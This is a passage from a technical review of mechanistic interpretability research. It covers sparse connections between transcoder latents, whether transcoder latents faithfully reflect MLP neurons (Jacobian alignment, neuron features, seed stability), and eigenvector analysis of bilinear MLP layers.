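|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights instead was much worse at every level. But keeping 15% of the 331 million weights leaves about 50 million, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, badly hurt the model's performance.

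A better measure of importance might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, and tens of percent remained even after the researchers excluded those they could not distinguish from zero. Most weights help very little, however. The most helpful 2.43% of all weights in the sample account for 90% of the helpful weights' total contribution, and the top 13.6% account for 99%. In the full model, 2.43% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the model's number of parameters. This estimate assumes that the effects of single weights can be added.

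The total effect of the harmful weights was about 8% of that of the helpful weights. The most effective helpful weight in each group also exceeded every harmful weight by a factor of ten or more. Training thus seems to get the most influential connections right and leave errors in connections that affect the output less.

It is unclear how far these proportions apply to larger models. The model has only one layer, so it has no long chains of latents, and its loss was still falling when training stopped after about 98 million tokens. Estimating helpfulness took a billion tokens of text even for a small sample of weights. Turner and colleagues do not think either measure scales well to frontier models, except perhaps for weights that lead directly to output tokens. They found that effectiveness gives results similar to those of ERA-type scores, which take less compute.

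### Learning a mask for the virtual weights

Drori's 2025 LessWrong post *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes a way to train dictionaries to work with few connections, rather than scoring the connections after training. The method trains a CLT and an attention SAE at every layer, together with a mask that contains a 0 or a 1 for every virtual weight. A latent can receive input from an upstream latent only if the mask entry for their connection is 1, and the mask is the same for every text.

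The system runs in two ways. In the ordinary forward pass, each dictionary reads the original model's activations. In the sparsely connected pass, it reads what the upstream latents have computed, through the masked weights:

F̃_d = σ( Σ_u (M_ud ⊙ V_ud) F̃_u )

F̃_u and F̃_d are the activations of an upstream and a downstream dictionary, V_ud is the table of virtual weights between them, M_ud is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The function σ determines which latents are active. After the first layer, the sparse pass is almost a separate model, although it still uses the original model's attention patterns and LayerNorm scales. Every latent also keeps a dense input from the token embeddings, so only the connections between latents are sparse.

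A switch between 0 and 1 gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Drori therefore stores an adjustable number for each connection, turns it into a value between 0 and 1, and keeps the connection if the value is above ½. The forward pass uses the rounded value, but the gradients are computed as if it had used the unrounded one. Training combines four losses:

- The ordinary reconstruction loss makes the dictionaries accurate when they read real activations.
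- The sparse reconstruction loss makes them accurate when they use only the masked connections.
- The faithfulness loss keeps the sparse pass close to the ordinary one.
- The mask loss penalises connections that stay on.

If training used only the two losses on the sparse pass, errors in early layers would corrupt the inputs to later layers, especially at the start of training. The sparse pass could also learn to reproduce the activations with mechanisms quite different from the model's. This is harder in the ordinary pass, because each dictionary has a single hidden layer and reads real activations.

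Drori tested the method on Pythia-70m, with 4,096 latents per dictionary and 200 million training tokens. Allowing more connections lowered the reconstruction error, but the error stayed high even with no masking. The sparse pass leaves out the errors of earlier dictionaries, so inaccuracies build up from layer to layer. Many latents also died, meaning they were never active on about a million test tokens. Ordinary dictionaries trained with the same code had a similar problem, which suggests a fault in the basic training setup, but more latents died in the sparse pass.

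In the run that Drori examined most closely, the median living latent had about 100 upstream connections. Some of the strongest made sense. For example, a latent for biographies, particularly passages about education, was connected most strongly to similar upstream latents, and latents further upstream responded to words such as "university" and "faculty". Others did not make sense, such as a strong connection to a latent for tokens after the letter "y" from one that responded after words such as "digital" and "visual". A latent for capitalised words after "of" had 169 connections, most of them from latents for "of" in different contexts, although a single latent for "of" would have been enough.

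Drori drew few conclusions from these results, expecting latents to be obviously easier to read only when they have fewer than about 20 connections, and doubting that the examples reveal much more than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs would. The post does not include that comparison, so there is no evidence yet that the mask improves on looking at the largest weights.

### A fixed mask or a penalty on each token

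The Jacobian penalty of Farnik and colleagues encourages each latent to depend on few upstream latents on any one token, but these can change from token to token. Suppose a latent is active in ten kinds of context and depends on five upstream latents in each, with no overlap between contexts. A fixed mask has to keep all 50 connections. The Jacobian has only five large entries for this latent on any one token, so the penalty treats it like a latent that always depends on the same five.

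The fixed mask is therefore stricter, and it gives the global description that virtual weights are meant to give. It also produces exact zeros, so researchers don't have to choose a threshold below which connections count as absent. However, strict sparsity may not suit some latents, because a latent with many real causes either keeps many connections or becomes less accurate.

The mask also covers a whole network instead of a single MLP, but it uses a lot of memory. Each pair of dictionaries in the Pythia experiment needs a table of 4,096² (about 17 million) entries, while the JSAE penalty needs only 32 × 32 entries per token.

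Drori suggests saving memory by training without a mask at first and then keeping about 1,000 candidate connections per latent, chosen by how often the latents occur together. Like TWERA, this approach could miss a negative weight from a latent that switches another one off, which a learned mask could keep.

### Noise or part of the computation

Deleted weights are hard to classify because they can be useless for the task but still part of what the network computes, as the example with three latents shows. Setting the six weights of −½ to zero gives a perfect copying circuit, with a lower loss than the original. The cleaned table better describes what the network has learned to do, but when latents 1 and 2 are both active, the original network outputs ½ and ½, and the cleaned version outputs 1 and 1.

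Interference weights matter most for unusual inputs. Such an input can activate latents that never activate together in ordinary text, and a weight that looked irrelevant in the training data then takes effect. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think it likely that researchers can mostly ignore interference when studying whether a model is aligned, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

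Some overlap is useful even on ordinary data. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, a network can arrange them so that interference strengthens the signal. Suppose two features are always active together at equal strength and their directions overlap by 0.3. Reading along the first direction gives 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 times the feature's strength, which the network can scale down to 1. Deleting the cross-connection would then leave only 0.77 of the feature's strength. A comparison with ideal weights would classify that connection as interference, but the loss test would correctly keep it.

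Another weakness of splitting each observed weight into an ideal part and noise is that connections can share a weight. In the smallest case of superposition, h = f_1 − f_2, a network that has to double both features needs only a single weight of 2. Adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4, so the observed weight is not the sum of the two ideal ones. Shi and colleagues note that this also casts doubt on parameter decomposition methods that assume such sums.

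It is hard to test whether deleting a connection is harmless. In Turner and colleagues' newline latent, the position weights on the direct path look unnecessary because attention cancels them, but deleting only those weights would leave attention's contribution uncancelled. In Drori's method, the dictionaries change while the mask is being learned, so the remaining latents can compensate for deleted connections. A low reconstruction error would then show that a sparse replacement exists, but not that the original connections were noise.

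A virtual weight can't be deleted from the original model on its own, because it is a product of matrices that also produce all the other virtual weights. In the three-latent example, removing all six unwanted weights would require a third dimension. The cleaned description therefore describes a larger network that the original approximates. Turner and colleagues also doubt that removing interference is enough to make that larger network readable, because so many of its weights are helpful. They suspect that the main obstacle is their choice of tokens and transcoder latents, since the same computation can be dense in one set of features and sparse in another.

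## Whether transcoder latents correspond to anything in the MLP

A virtual weight connects two transcoder latents, so it describes the original model only if those latents reflect how the MLPs compute. Training does not ensure this, because two layers can produce the same outputs on ordinary text through different computations. Interpretability does not ensure it either. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found transcoder latents significantly more interpretable than SAE latents, but a latent can respond to a clear pattern in the text that the MLP handles in some other way.

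*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains that the problem is specific to transcoders. An SAE describes what the activations contain, and any interpretable set of directions that reconstructs them is a valid description. A transcoder is supposed to describe a mechanism, so it can be wrong even when every output is right. A description is mechanistically faithful if it matches both the original network's output and how the network computes it.

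### The same output by another route

Olah's note, which he presents as very preliminary, gives a small example. The layer to be imitated takes the absolute value of each coordinate, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each input coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. On such data a transcoder finds the right latents, one for each neuron. Olah then made a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear 5% of the time. The transcoder gained a latent that detects p and writes p, adding this to the output:

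p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The transcoder's latents for the first three coordinates rotated so that they stay off on the input p. The original layer does not treat p specially, so the transcoder had memorised something the layer had not.

The sparsity penalty leads the transcoder to memorise the repeated data point p, because handling p properly takes three active latents, while the latent that memorises p does it alone. Olah found that memorisation depends on how often p appears multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

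To see the difference, let λ = 1 and b = 2. On p itself, p·x = 3, so the latent has activation 1 and the output is correct. If the first coordinate falls to 0.9, the layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). For the first three coordinates, the two Jacobians at p are

layer: [1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1]

transcoder: [1, 1, 1; 1, 1, 1; 1, 1, 1]

According to the transcoder, each output depends on all three inputs, although two of them are irrelevant.

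### Jacobian alignment

These derivatives suggest a way to measure faithfulness. Jacobian alignment treats the two Jacobians as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine similarity between them:

alignment = Σ_ij A_ij B_ij / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

A is the Jacobian of the MLP and B is the Jacobian of the transcoder, both taken from the layer's input vector to its output vector. JSAEs penalise a different Jacobian, the one between latents. In the example, the alignment is 3 / (√3 × 3) ≈ 0.58, although the transcoder's output at p has no error.

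The measure comes from *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They thought that transcoders break a computation into too many narrow pieces, such as the lookup-table latents for 6 + 9, and proposed a different replacement for the MLP, called a MOLT:

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t·x − b_t) U_t V_t x

An active transcoder latent always writes in the same direction, whereas an active transform in a MOLT multiplies the whole input x by a matrix U_t V_t, so the direction it writes in depends on x. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best results came from matrices with ranks between 32 and 512.

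In Anthropic's 18-layer model, MOLTs had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than transcoders with the same number of active parts. Transcoders' alignment seemed to get worse as they grew. Part of the gap arises because each active latent f adds one rank-one matrix, d_f e_fᵀ, to the transcoder's Jacobian, so 50 active latents give a rank of at most 50, while an MLP's Jacobian can have a rank in the thousands. But MOLTs are less convenient than transcoders, because a transform has no fixed write direction and so there are no virtual weights from one transform to the next. Lindsey and colleagues also measured how strongly each transform connects SAE latents before and after the layer, but found the results hard to interpret, presumably because of interference.

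A transcoder can also be trained to match the MLP's Jacobian. Olah added a penalty on ‖Av − Bv‖², where A and B are the two Jacobians and v is a random vector. On average this penalises the whole difference between them, and it takes little compute. The penalty removed the memorised latent, although some of the others stayed slightly rotated. He doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, switching it on should produce one large singular value in the Jacobian for that feature and nine small ones for the side effects, which a good description would leave out.

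### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for latents in existing transcoders that match single MLP neurons. The models they studied have gated MLPs, in which neuron i multiplies two readings of the input:

a_i = σ(g_i) u_i, with g_i = w_gate·x and u_i = w_up·x

When g_i is large and positive, σ(g_i) is close to g_i, and the neuron's gradient is about u_i w_gate + g_i w_up. If u_i and g_i have similar magnitudes, the gradient points along w_up + w_gate when u_i is positive and along w_up − w_gate when u_i is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign of u_i, each with its own read direction. The write direction is the neuron's column of the output matrix, with the sign reversed for the negative unit.

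A latent counts as a neuron feature if its encoder direction is close to a neuron's read direction and its decoder direction is close to the same neuron's write direction. Both cosine similarities must be above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. Chance would not produce such matches. Gemma 3 4B has a 2,560-dimensional residual stream and 10,240 neurons per MLP, and even the closest of 20,480 random directions, two per neuron, would have a similarity below 0.1 to a given latent's direction.

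Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active much more often than other latents. These are the figures for four transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, each with about 262,000 latents, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and with a threshold of 0.6:

| Model | Share of latents | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
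| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The study covers 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. At the stricter threshold of 0.7, neuron features account for 14% to 59% of activations, averaged over the second half of each model's layers. The share is more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. It is lower in early layers in most of the models.

A neuron feature usually tracks its neuron closely, but it is active only about a third as often, in a subset of the contexts where the neuron is active. To track the neuron this closely, a latent has to match it in both its encoder and decoder directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski took a sample of latents whose decoders were all very close to a neuron's and tested how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the latent is active, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. The median was 0.96 for latents with an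 encoder similarity between 0.7 and 0.85, but only 0.22 for those between 0.3 and 0.5.

In another experiment, they trained a new MLP to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, using the same design and number of neurons. The new MLP explained about 98% of the variance in the original's outputs, but 27% of the original neurons had no match in it at the 0.7 threshold. Training on outputs alone failed to recover these neurons even in an MLP of the same design, so one can't expect it to make a transcoder recover the mechanism.

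### The alignment of the remaining latents

A latent could match no single neuron and still describe the MLP correctly, for example by combining several neurons. In that case its rank-one matrix should help to reproduce the MLP's Jacobian. For a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski computed the alignment for all active latents, for neuron features only, and for the rest:

| Latents included | Jacobian alignment |
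|---|---|
| All | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All others | about 0.05 |

Other late layers and the larger Gemma models gave similar results, with the remaining latents at around 0.1. Adding these latents to the neuron features brings no gain, so they contribute enough incorrect structure to cancel the benefit of any correct structure.

The rank limit doesn't explain the low total. Shabalin and Piotrowski imposed the same limit on the MLP by keeping only as many neurons as the transcoder had active latents, and alignment in late layers was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than with the transcoder.

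An alignment of 0.05 is still well above the roughly 0.0004 typical of two unrelated random matrices of this size. The other latents therefore have some relation to the MLP's derivatives, though it may be only that both are weighted toward directions that are common in the activations.

### Repeating the training with another seed

If a latent reflects something in the MLP, it should reappear when training starts from a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this kind of test on SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They count a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to those of a single latent in the other run. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared.

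Shabalin and Piotrowski applied a similar test to transcoders they trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Some use the TopK rule, and others use JumpReLU, which keeps an activation only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.

| Transcoder | Latents | Found again with another seed | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 33,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 |
| TopK | 262,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 |
| TopK | 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 |
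| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 |

In the smallest TopK transcoder, 94% of neuron features reappeared, compared with 9% of other latents. In the largest, the figures were 91% and 1%. Making the dictionary 32 times larger thus added few latents that training finds reliably.

The JumpReLU transcoder gave a very different result. At least 54,000 of its latents reappeared without matching a neuron, about four times the number of neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge these latents but don't explain them. Their existence contradicts the simple reading that only neuron features are reproducible, and most of the open transcoders in the survey use JumpReLU.

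Short training may also explain some of the instability. The TopK transcoders were trained on about 490 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose trained their main SAEs on 8 billion and found that longer training increases the overlap between seeds. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same trend for SAEs with 64 or 128 active latents, but with 256 it finds almost no stability at any training length.

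Latents that don't reappear across training runs may still reflect real structure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. Individually, these unstable latents had little effect on the reconstruction or on the model's predictions, but as a group they spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. The latents from each run therefore seem to be different axes for the same subspace. If transcoders behave this way too, a group of unstable latents could describe something real in the MLP, but one could not treat any single latent in the group as a unit of the computation.

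### Distance from the starting point

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared trained latents with their random starting directions. In a TopK transcoder, the encoders of neuron features had a median similarity to their starting directions near zero. For the other latents, the median was 0.48, and many were above 0.8. A direction that has hardly moved reflects the random start more than the MLP. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most latents that were ever active had rotated far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

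They then initialized the encoders of another TopK transcoder at neuron directions plus some noise. After training, 92% of the encoders still had a similarity of at least 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% after random initialization. In one such comparison, with 32 active latents, the fraction of variance unexplained was 0.209 after neuron initialization and 0.195 after random initialization. Two dictionaries with very different read directions can reconstruct the MLP about equally well, so the training objective does little to determine which one is learned.

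### Addition in Llama

A behaviour with a known mechanism allows a more direct test. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP, which respond periodically to the numbers being added. Switching those neurons off lowers accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski took an open transcoder for the same layer and selected the 87 latents that write most directly into the subspace used by these neurons. Subtracting those latents' contributions from the MLP's output lowered accuracy to 30.6%.

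The main text of the paper credits this drop to neuron features, but its appendix gives a more complicated picture:

| Latents removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| 63 closely aligned with neurons | 75.2% |
| 24 less aligned | no noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Removing the 24 alone has no effect, but removing them after the 63 causes a further drop of 45 percentage points. The model seems to work to some degree when either group is removed, but not when both are. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training, but the combined result makes that hard to accept. The selection also favoured neuron features, because it picked latents that write where the 28 neurons write.

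### What transcoders find that neurons do not

Transcoders do have advantages over neurons. The most active neurons alone reconstruct the output of a Gemma MLP very poorly. With a learned linear correction, they still reconstruct it less well than a transcoder, although replacing the MLPs with them disturbs the model's predictions less. That second comparison is biased towards the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to preserve the predictions, and the usual transcoder loss has no such term.

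Transcoder latents are also much better than neurons at representing specific word pairs such as "social security". For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent or neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, this was true for 75.6% of the latents and none of the neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, it was true for 21.7% of the latents with one transcoder and 2.6% with another, so the advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained.

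One case study shows how a latent can separate meanings that a neuron mixes. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in its 22nd layer are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "ted". A TopK transcoder had two latents whose strongest examples contained only "red". The decoder of one was close to a weighted sum of four neurons:

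0.68 n₁ + 0.38 n₂ + 0.15 n₃ + 0.09 n₄

The similarity was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for n₁ alone, where n₁ is the neuron for "red" and "transparent" and n₂ is the one for colours. The latent's write direction is understandably related to the weights, even though the latent is not a neuron feature. In the pruned circuit, the Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer had only neuron features, one of which mixed "red" and "transparent" as its neuron does.

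In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight are active at a time. The neurons are mostly interpretable, so they can serve as ground truth for testing transcoders. A transcoder's write directions had an average similarity of 0.709 to those of the neurons, compared with 0.465 for an SAE. Transcoders can therefore recover much of a mechanism that is sparse.

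Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the sparse MLP was spread mainly over about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron combined about 150 of those neurons. A transcoder that recovered the sparse MLP's neurons from the dense MLP would be an excellent description of it but would contain few neuron features, so counting neuron features can underestimate how much a transcoder has recovered. Jacobian alignment is the fairer test because it does not require a latent to match one neuron.

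### Limits of the evidence

Shabalin and Piotrowski's three main findings come from two kinds of transcoder. They split the Jacobian alignment only for JumpReLU transcoders, whereas their results on seeds and starting directions are clear only for TopK. Many JumpReLU latents outside the neuron features are reproducible and have moved far from their starting directions. It would be useful to know whether these latents have a higher Jacobian alignment than the rest.

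The Jacobian comparison also covers only small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger ones. They studied only base models, mostly on English text.

The comparison with neurons covers only two cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), both narrow. In these, the more a latent writes to later layers, the less well it tends to match neurons (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives a reason to worry about such latents. In a toy network that computes a logical function in two steps, a CLT can produce the right outputs with latents that go straight from the input to the final answer, skipping the intermediate step.

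The usual sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it multiplies a latent's activation by the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. At an activation of 1, one latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.4, while two separate latents that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 2. The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary, but the concern applies directly to the CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues' global weights are based on.

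### Labelling weights with latents

The label for a neuron feature applies to a definite part of the model, the neuron's input weights and its column of the output matrix. But the label may be too narrow. A latent for "red" covers only some of the contexts that activate the neuron for "red" and "transparent", so the neuron's weights need at least two labels. Superposition then reappears as several meanings attached to the same weights.

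The connection strengths are less secure than the labels. Suppose the write direction of one neuron feature and the read direction of a later one each have a similarity of 0.7 to their neurons. With all vectors at length 1, they are

d = 0.7 m + 0.71 q

e = 0.7 n + 0.71 r

where m and n are the neurons' own directions and q and r are what remains. The virtual weight is

e·d ≈ 0.49 (n·m) + 0.5 (n·q + r·m) + 0.51 (r·q)

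Only the first term comes from the connection between the two neurons, and it counts for half that connection's real strength. The other terms could outweigh it or reverse the sign of the total. At a similarity of 0.95, the first term's coefficient is 0.90. It is therefore safer to take the description from the latent and the connection strength from the neurons' own weights.

A latent that combines a few neurons, like the one for "red", can label that combination if its read and write directions both fit the neurons. For most other latents, no one has identified the corresponding weights. These latents can still describe what is in the text and help predict the MLP's output, but a virtual weight between two of them is evidence only about the transcoders until an experiment on the model's own weights confirms it.

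## Bilinear MLPs and other models built to have readable weights

Transcoders replace MLPs because the nonlinearity makes an MLP's weights hard to interpret. Researchers can also build the language model so that it needs no replacement. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) removes the nonlinearity from a gated MLP, which leaves a layer that researchers can decompose exactly using linear algebra. A team at OpenAI keeps the nonlinearity but trains models in which almost every weight is zero.

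### A layer made only of products

A bilinear layer multiplies the two readings of a gated MLP without putting either through a nonlinearity first:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

y = P g(x)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and P is the output matrix. If w_a and v_a are the rows of W and V that belong to neuron a, its activation is

g_a = (w_a · x)(v_a · x) = Σ_i Σ_j w_ai v_aj x_i x_j

Each neuron is a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates, and so is each output. For output k, the weight on the product x_i x_j is

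b_kij = Σ_a p_ka w_ai v_aj

The weights b_kij form a third-order tensor (a table with three indices), and y_k = Σ_i Σ_j b_kij x_i x_j holds exactly for every input. A ReLU layer has no such fixed table, because which neurons are active depends on the input.

The tensor makes the layer easier to analyse but does not shorten its description. With 512 dimensions and 2,048 neurons, the three matrices have about 3 million entries and the tensor has 134 million. Appending a constant 1 to the input lets the tensor include biases. Without biases, the layer gives the same output for x and −x. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and saw no harm to performance.

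### Eigenvectors as input patterns

Suppose we want to know what moves the output in some direction u, such as the direction that makes an image classifier answer "3". Adding up the tensor's slices, weighted by the entries of u, gives a square matrix Q:

Q_ij = Σ_k u_k b_kij

u · y = xᵀ Q x

Since x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, only the sum Q_ij + Q_ji affects the output. We can therefore replace both entries with their average, which makes Q symmetric. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors v_1 to v_d, which we can take to have length 1, with real eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_d. The output becomes

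u · y = λ_1 (v_1 · x)² + … + λ_d (v_d · x)²

Each eigenvector is an input pattern that raises the output if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if negative. Each term involves only one pattern.

The simplest interesting case is a single neuron that multiplies two coordinates, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Its output is x_1 x_2, and the symmetric matrix is [0, ½; ½, 0]. The eigenvectors are the sum direction (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue +½, and the difference direction (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. Written out, this is

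x_1 x_2 = ¼ (x_1 + x_2)² − ¼ (x_1 − x_2)²

| Input | From the sum | From the difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |
| (3, −1) | 1 | −4 | −3 |

If both inputs are features that are either off or positive, the neuron works like a logical AND. One feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally, and the two terms cancel. But the eigenvectors are the sum and difference of the two features, so someone who looked only at the eigenvectors would have to work out that together they compute an AND.

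### Image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues first tried this on small classifiers with one bilinear layer, trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors match the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive but generally match things a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve at the top right. For clothing, the eigenvectors mostly detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

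Negative eigenvalues reveal suppression, which the Jacobian penalty and the co-activation scores can miss. For example, one badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The model still classified it correctly because the negative patterns lowered the score for 5 much less than the scores for the other digits.

Only a few eigenvectors matter for each digit. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept ten of the 300 eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of accuracy. The leading eigenvectors are also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. However, they are readable only with the right training. Without random noise added to the images during training, the eigenvectors put weight on pixels near the border that are almost never on, a sign of overfitting.

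Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on a task from a public interpretability challenge whose answer was already known. The classifier had to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or the negative of that image. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had worked out this rule from the original network, but they needed the training data and a hint. The bilinear network had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target image. However, the task suits the method unusually well, because a squared dot product responds equally to a pattern and its negative. The method also could not have solved the original challenge, because that network was not bilinear.

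Pearce and colleagues then used the eigenvectors to attack the digit classifier. They wanted a mask that, when added to any image, would make the model see a 3. Eigenvectors of different digits overlap, so adding the eigenvector itself could also activate patterns for other digits. They therefore solved for a mask m_i with

v_i · m_i = 1, and v_j · m_i = 0 for the other eigenvectors in the set

The masks lowered accuracy much more than masks with the same pixels in random order, and the model misclassified many of the images as a 3. Masks confined to the rarely used border pixels also worked on a model trained without noise. Building the masks required no training and no runs of the model, so their effect shows that the eigenvectors describe what drives its answers.

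### SAE latents at both ends

In a classifier, the answers themselves supply the output directions. Inside a language model, Pearce and colleagues take them from SAEs. Let e be the encoder direction of an output latent, and compute Q for u = e. If a second SAE writes the layer's input as a sum of active latents with activations z and decoder directions d, then

e · y = Σ_b Σ_c z_b z_c (d_bᵀ Q d_c) + error terms

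The factor in brackets is a fixed weight that connects a pair of input latents to one output latent. It resembles a virtual weight between transcoder latents, but it comes from the MLP's own matrices. It does not depend on which other latents are active, unlike the derivative with respect to z_b, which is 2 Σ_c z_c (d_bᵀ Q d_c).

The main example uses SAEs with 2,048 latents, so each output latent has about 2.1 million of these weights, one for each possible pair of input latents. On a token with 30 active latents, only 465 of them contribute.

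The example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output latent, which Pearce and colleagues call "not-good", is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its strongest pairs combine a latent for negation with a latent that predicts negative words such as "bad". Either kind alone has almost no effect, but when the word "not" appears in a story that seems to be heading for "bad", the two together shift the prediction towards "good".

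The eigenvalues show that this is the product x_1 x_2 again. Two stand out from the rest, at 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair in the two-dimensional case. The SAE latents make the circuit much easier to understand than the eigenvectors would alone. The two eigenvectors predict the output latent's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 for its larger activations only. Much of the variation in its activation is therefore unexplained, and Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the circuit.

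They also tested output latents more broadly, in this model and in two others with 162 and 335 million parameters trained on web text. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a latent's activation, and two raised most latents above 0.75, which corresponds to 56% of the variance. These figures cover only tokens on which the latent is active, and the correlations are generally lower when it is inactive. A few eigenvectors therefore predict how strongly a latent responds better than they predict whether it responds at all.

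The correlation also depends on the SAE. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on one layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and used two eigenvectors per latent:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The reconstruction error barely changed while the correlation more than tripled. Although SAEs train only on activations, longer training made their latents match simple structure in the weights. This gives some support to the idea that dictionary features can label which directions weights take as input and produce as output. But a dictionary can reconstruct activations well long before its features are suitable for labeling weights. In the shorter runs, the latents formed two groups, one with high correlations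 and one with low. The low group may be latents that had not yet moved far from their random starting directions.

### The cost of leaving out the nonlinearity

In small language models, bilinear layers perform almost as well as the alternatives. Pearce and colleagues compared them with two gated layers, ReGLU, which uses ReLU in the gate, and SwiGLU, the smooth version common in current models. These are the losses of six-layer models trained on children's stories:

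| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needs 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but each training step takes longer, so the advantage disappears when training time is fixed. Faster code for the gated layers could restore the advantage.

Converting an existing model to bilinear layers requires retraining. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually making its gate function linear over 120 million tokens and then training for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy trained on the same text with its gate unchanged. This increase is modest, but nobody has shown that the converted layers still compute their outputs in the way the original layers did. Analysing the original weights as if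 they were bilinear could also mislead, because a gated neuron is almost off when its gate input is strongly negative, whereas a bilinear neuron would give a large output.

### How far the method is free of data

The eigenvectors of Q come from the weights alone, but that does not make the explanation independent of data. One limit is that eigenvectors are perpendicular, so each output direction has at most as many as the input has dimensions. Suppose an output in two dimensions should respond to three patterns, with directions a, b and c at 120 degrees to one another:

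(a · x)² + (b · x)² + (c · x)² = 1.5 (x_1² + x_2²)

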